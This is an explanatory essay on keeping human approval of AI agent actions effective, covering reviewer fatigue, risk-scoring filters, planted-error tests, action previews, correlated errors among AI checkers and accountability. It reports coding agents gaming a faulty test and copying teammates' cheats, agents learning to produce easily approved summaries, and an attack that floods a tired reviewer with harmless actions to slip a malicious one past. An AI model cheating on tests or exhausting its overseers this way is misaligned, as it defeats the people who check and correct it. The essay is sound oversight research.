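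Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If the classifier catches 89 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest, it will block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Nearly one in five of the actions sent to a reviewer would then be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all proposed actions. People easily miss rare targets, so the higher rate should make the reviewer more effective.

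But the tenth dangerous action goes ahead without human approval. Reviewing blocked actions lets the user correct the classifier's mistaken refusals, but not its mistaken approvals. It can even reduce safety, because a user who gets used to false alarms may approve an action that the classifier was right to block, just as some prescribers override valid drug warnings.

A user can still watch the agent and interrupt it, which resembles the two-person rule more than the four-eyes principle. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Supervising an agent this way takes continuous attention, but Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under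 the previous default. One engineer in the article usually runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working overnight.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the software company Gusto does this by leaving auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checking each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

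An engineer who switches to manual approval also gives up the classifier's check. On the test's figures, that would be a bad trade for someone who reads prompts the way the testers did. Switching makes more sense for an engineer who knows the system, has chosen to review one risky change and sees only a few prompts. The voluntary double-checks in Sydney had similar advantages, but none of the 1,053 people in the test reviewed prompts under these conditions.

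## Proposals for keeping human approval of AI actions effective

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts, so an obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Other proposals include testing the approvers, changing who approves, improving what they see, and having AI do more of the checking. Researchers have studied the problem much more than the remedies, and much of the evidence comes from simulations or other fields.

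### Sending people fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A program scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead without review, and the reviewer decides on the rest. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones that use up attention.

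In Turan's model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 percent. With C = 25, the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20 percent chance from the 65th on.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and varied the threshold.

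| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. With C = 25, a program that sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer turns 50 harmless actions into 44 requests, and the malicious action then gets through about 40 percent of the time. A program that sends 26 percent creates only 13 requests, so the reviewer is still fresh. This helps only if the program also sends the malicious action for review.

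Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption about how reviewers tire, and no people took part. The model's fresh reviewer is also perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. For such reviewers, a budget might keep detection near 17 percent instead of letting it fall to 5 percent. This would help, but most dangerous commands would still get through.

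A budget also means that nobody checks the actions the filter passes. Turan's filter did poorly on these hard cases. To stop it from passing any dangerous action, Turan had to set the threshold so low that it sent nearly every safe action to the reviewer too. Reviewers may also disagree on what a better filter should look for. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

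An organization could have someone read a random sample of the actions that the filter passed. But if one in 1,000 of those actions is dangerous, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a dangerous one. Sampling would reveal frequent failures but would probably miss rare ones.

### Planting errors to test the approver

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe what an AI agent may do and what limits it. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which fined Citibank. The proposal ranks agents by autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

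Even if a bank's software asks for approval, the agent belongs in the second tier rather than the first if the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex. The evidence includes how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. People who checked circuit boards after a robot took about as long as people working alone, yet still seemed to miss more defects. A rejection rate is also of little use unless someone knows which proposals were bad.

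Hsu and colleagues therefore add habituation tests. From time to time, the bank would plant a proposal with a material error, record whether the reviewer catches it, and block the proposal before it takes effect. At Citibank, a mock loan entry with only the PRINCIPAL box ticked would probably have passed both reviews and shown that the reviewers had learned the wrong rule. But the test's designer would have had to know the right rule and think of testing it.

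Airports have planted threats in this way for years, using Threat Image Projection software that adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* says the method also makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tens of thousands of these images and updates them as it learns of new threats, according to its page *Covert Testing*.

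Planting errors is of limited use if nobody collects and studies the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported required data on screeners' ability to identify prohibited items, and TSA officials said they did not systematically analyze the results for national trends. There is less public evidence of how well American screeners do on such tests, and GAO withheld the scores from a public report on how TSA measures its screeners.

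Measuring one approver accurately also takes many tests. Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 27 to 73 percent. At one planted error per 100 proposals, 20 tests would take 2,000 proposals. Planting errors more often would produce an estimate sooner but use more of the approver's time.

Approvers may also get better at finding only the kinds of error the bank plants, much as Becker's students did with letters. The bank would need to keep changing the errors it plants, preferably by copying real ones that approvers missed.

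### Separating roles and rotating people

An approver who does well on such tests may still get worse with time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed.

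Someone who supervises a coding agent writes less code and may gradually lose the skill to judge it. Supervisors also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan exactly or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that training an agent to win approval could make this worse. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent may learn to write more of them.

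One proposed remedy is role separation, which keeps people who benefit from an agent's output from approving it. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with AI and without it. Shifts and compulsory breaks limit how long anyone supervises, and regular work without AI keeps skills in practice. Approvers can also record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it influences them less. Managers should reward careful review and drop targets that reward volume.

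Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that explanations can also mislead people and that no screen design makes up for an overlong session. The third is that AI will become aligned enough to need no oversight. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that ratings from tired people are a poor training signal.

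The reply about tools and explanations is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on how AI develops. The reply about adaptation is weaker, because there is little evidence that supervising agents causes lasting harm. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on older research on automation, workers' own accounts and early studies of people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. Most of their remedies are sensible adaptations from other fields, but were not tested on people approving agents' actions.

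Separation and rotation also leave reviewers knowing less about the task or the system. A reviewer who didn't give the agent its instructions may not know what the user wanted, and a newcomer to a system may not recognize an odd command. A company could rotate approvals within a small group who all know the system, but a team of two has little room to rotate.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors and tracking how long approvals take. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. Approvers who know they are being timed may simply wait longer before clicking.

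### Showing what an action will do

Even an alert and skilled approver needs enough information to judge a request. Hsu and colleagues propose showing the approver the specific resource an action would affect and the consequence. They also sort actions into 12 classes, mostly by how easy they are to undo.

| Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Drafting an email for a person to send | Yes, fully |
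| Writing an internal case note | Yes |
| Merging code or closing a case | In part |
| Notifying a customer | With difficulty |
| Sending a payment | No |

An agent could write a case note without approval but always need approval to send a payment, whatever the payment's risk score. This would limit the harm from poor risk scoring. Software outside the agent should produce the description of the action that the approver sees, because an agent's own account can be wrong or misleading. For a request to delete a folder, the software could list the files and show whether a backup exists.

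The best evidence for this is the experiment in which an AI checker did much better once it could see which files a command had changed in an isolated environment. However, a trial run only works for effects that software can reproduce, such as file deletions. It can't show what a customer will do after reading an email.

Approving actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. An approver who sees each step separately may never consider the transaction as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. This would help only if the changes can wait for approval or be reversed.

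More information also takes longer to read, which uses up the attention a budget is meant to save. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a clearer display did little to improve accuracy. The most useful addition is probably a fact the approver can compare with what they expected, such as the total amount leaving the bank.

### AI checkers that share errors

An AI checker doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's test, the auto mode classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A company might therefore add a second AI checker. If the second is a copy of the first, it may catch a slip, because a model's answers vary somewhat from one attempt to the next. It is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because both copies have had the same training, and if one misunderstands a rule, the other probably will too.

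In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 64 of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96.

Two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was also small, and a program determined which planted errors each review found, with no manual check.

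Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

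All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people were divided on some questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible.

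More capable models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 percent for questions about law.

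In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. An approval system can let any checker refuse an action, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, rather than follow the majority. Then only one checker has to notice a fault to stop the action, but each extra checker also means more mistaken refusals.

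Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, show how much good work those refusals could block. They had ten models review correct and incorrect code written by AI agents. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the incorrect code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Auto mode's classifier did much better on clearly dangerous commands, presumably because they are easier to recognize than incorrect code, which can look very much like correct code.

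Outside evidence was more useful than another model's opinion. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents projects of 20 successive requests and ran hidden tests after each request. The agents completed 51 percent of the projects without feedback, and 59 percent when they were notified that a request had failed verification and given one chance to repair it.

Bad behavior can also spread among the agents whose work a checker reviews. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

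In another experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the record nearly always marked as rejected. Other agents can copy a bad proposal even after a checker refuses it, so hiding refused work from them should help.

Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. The problem also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

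### Who is responsible for an approval

A company may keep a human approver partly so that there is someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The approver absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people often can't do the checking that human oversight policies require, but that their presence can make a flawed system seem acceptable.

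An approver who gets 500 requests in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Approvers can't realistically refuse if the requests don't show what an action affects, or if a manager counts refusals against them. Blaming the approver may then draw attention away from whoever set up the job. Amazon, for example, blamed user error for the Kiro outage, although it had chosen to give its AI tools the same permissions as their operators.

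However, removing the named approver could make matters worse. If nobody's name is on a decision, everyone involved can blame someone else, and an injured customer may have no one to question. Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more careful, as the prospect of individual feedback did in one of Cymek's experiments. But approvers also need enough time and information, which accountability doesn't provide.

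It seems fair to hold approvers responsible for approving bad proposals they could realistically have refused. The people who decide how many requests an approver gets and what information each request includes should answer for the rest. Hsu and colleagues' draft would require a named owner to sign the description of each agent. An owner who signed a description saying that a person approves every material action would need evidence that those approvals were not reflexive.
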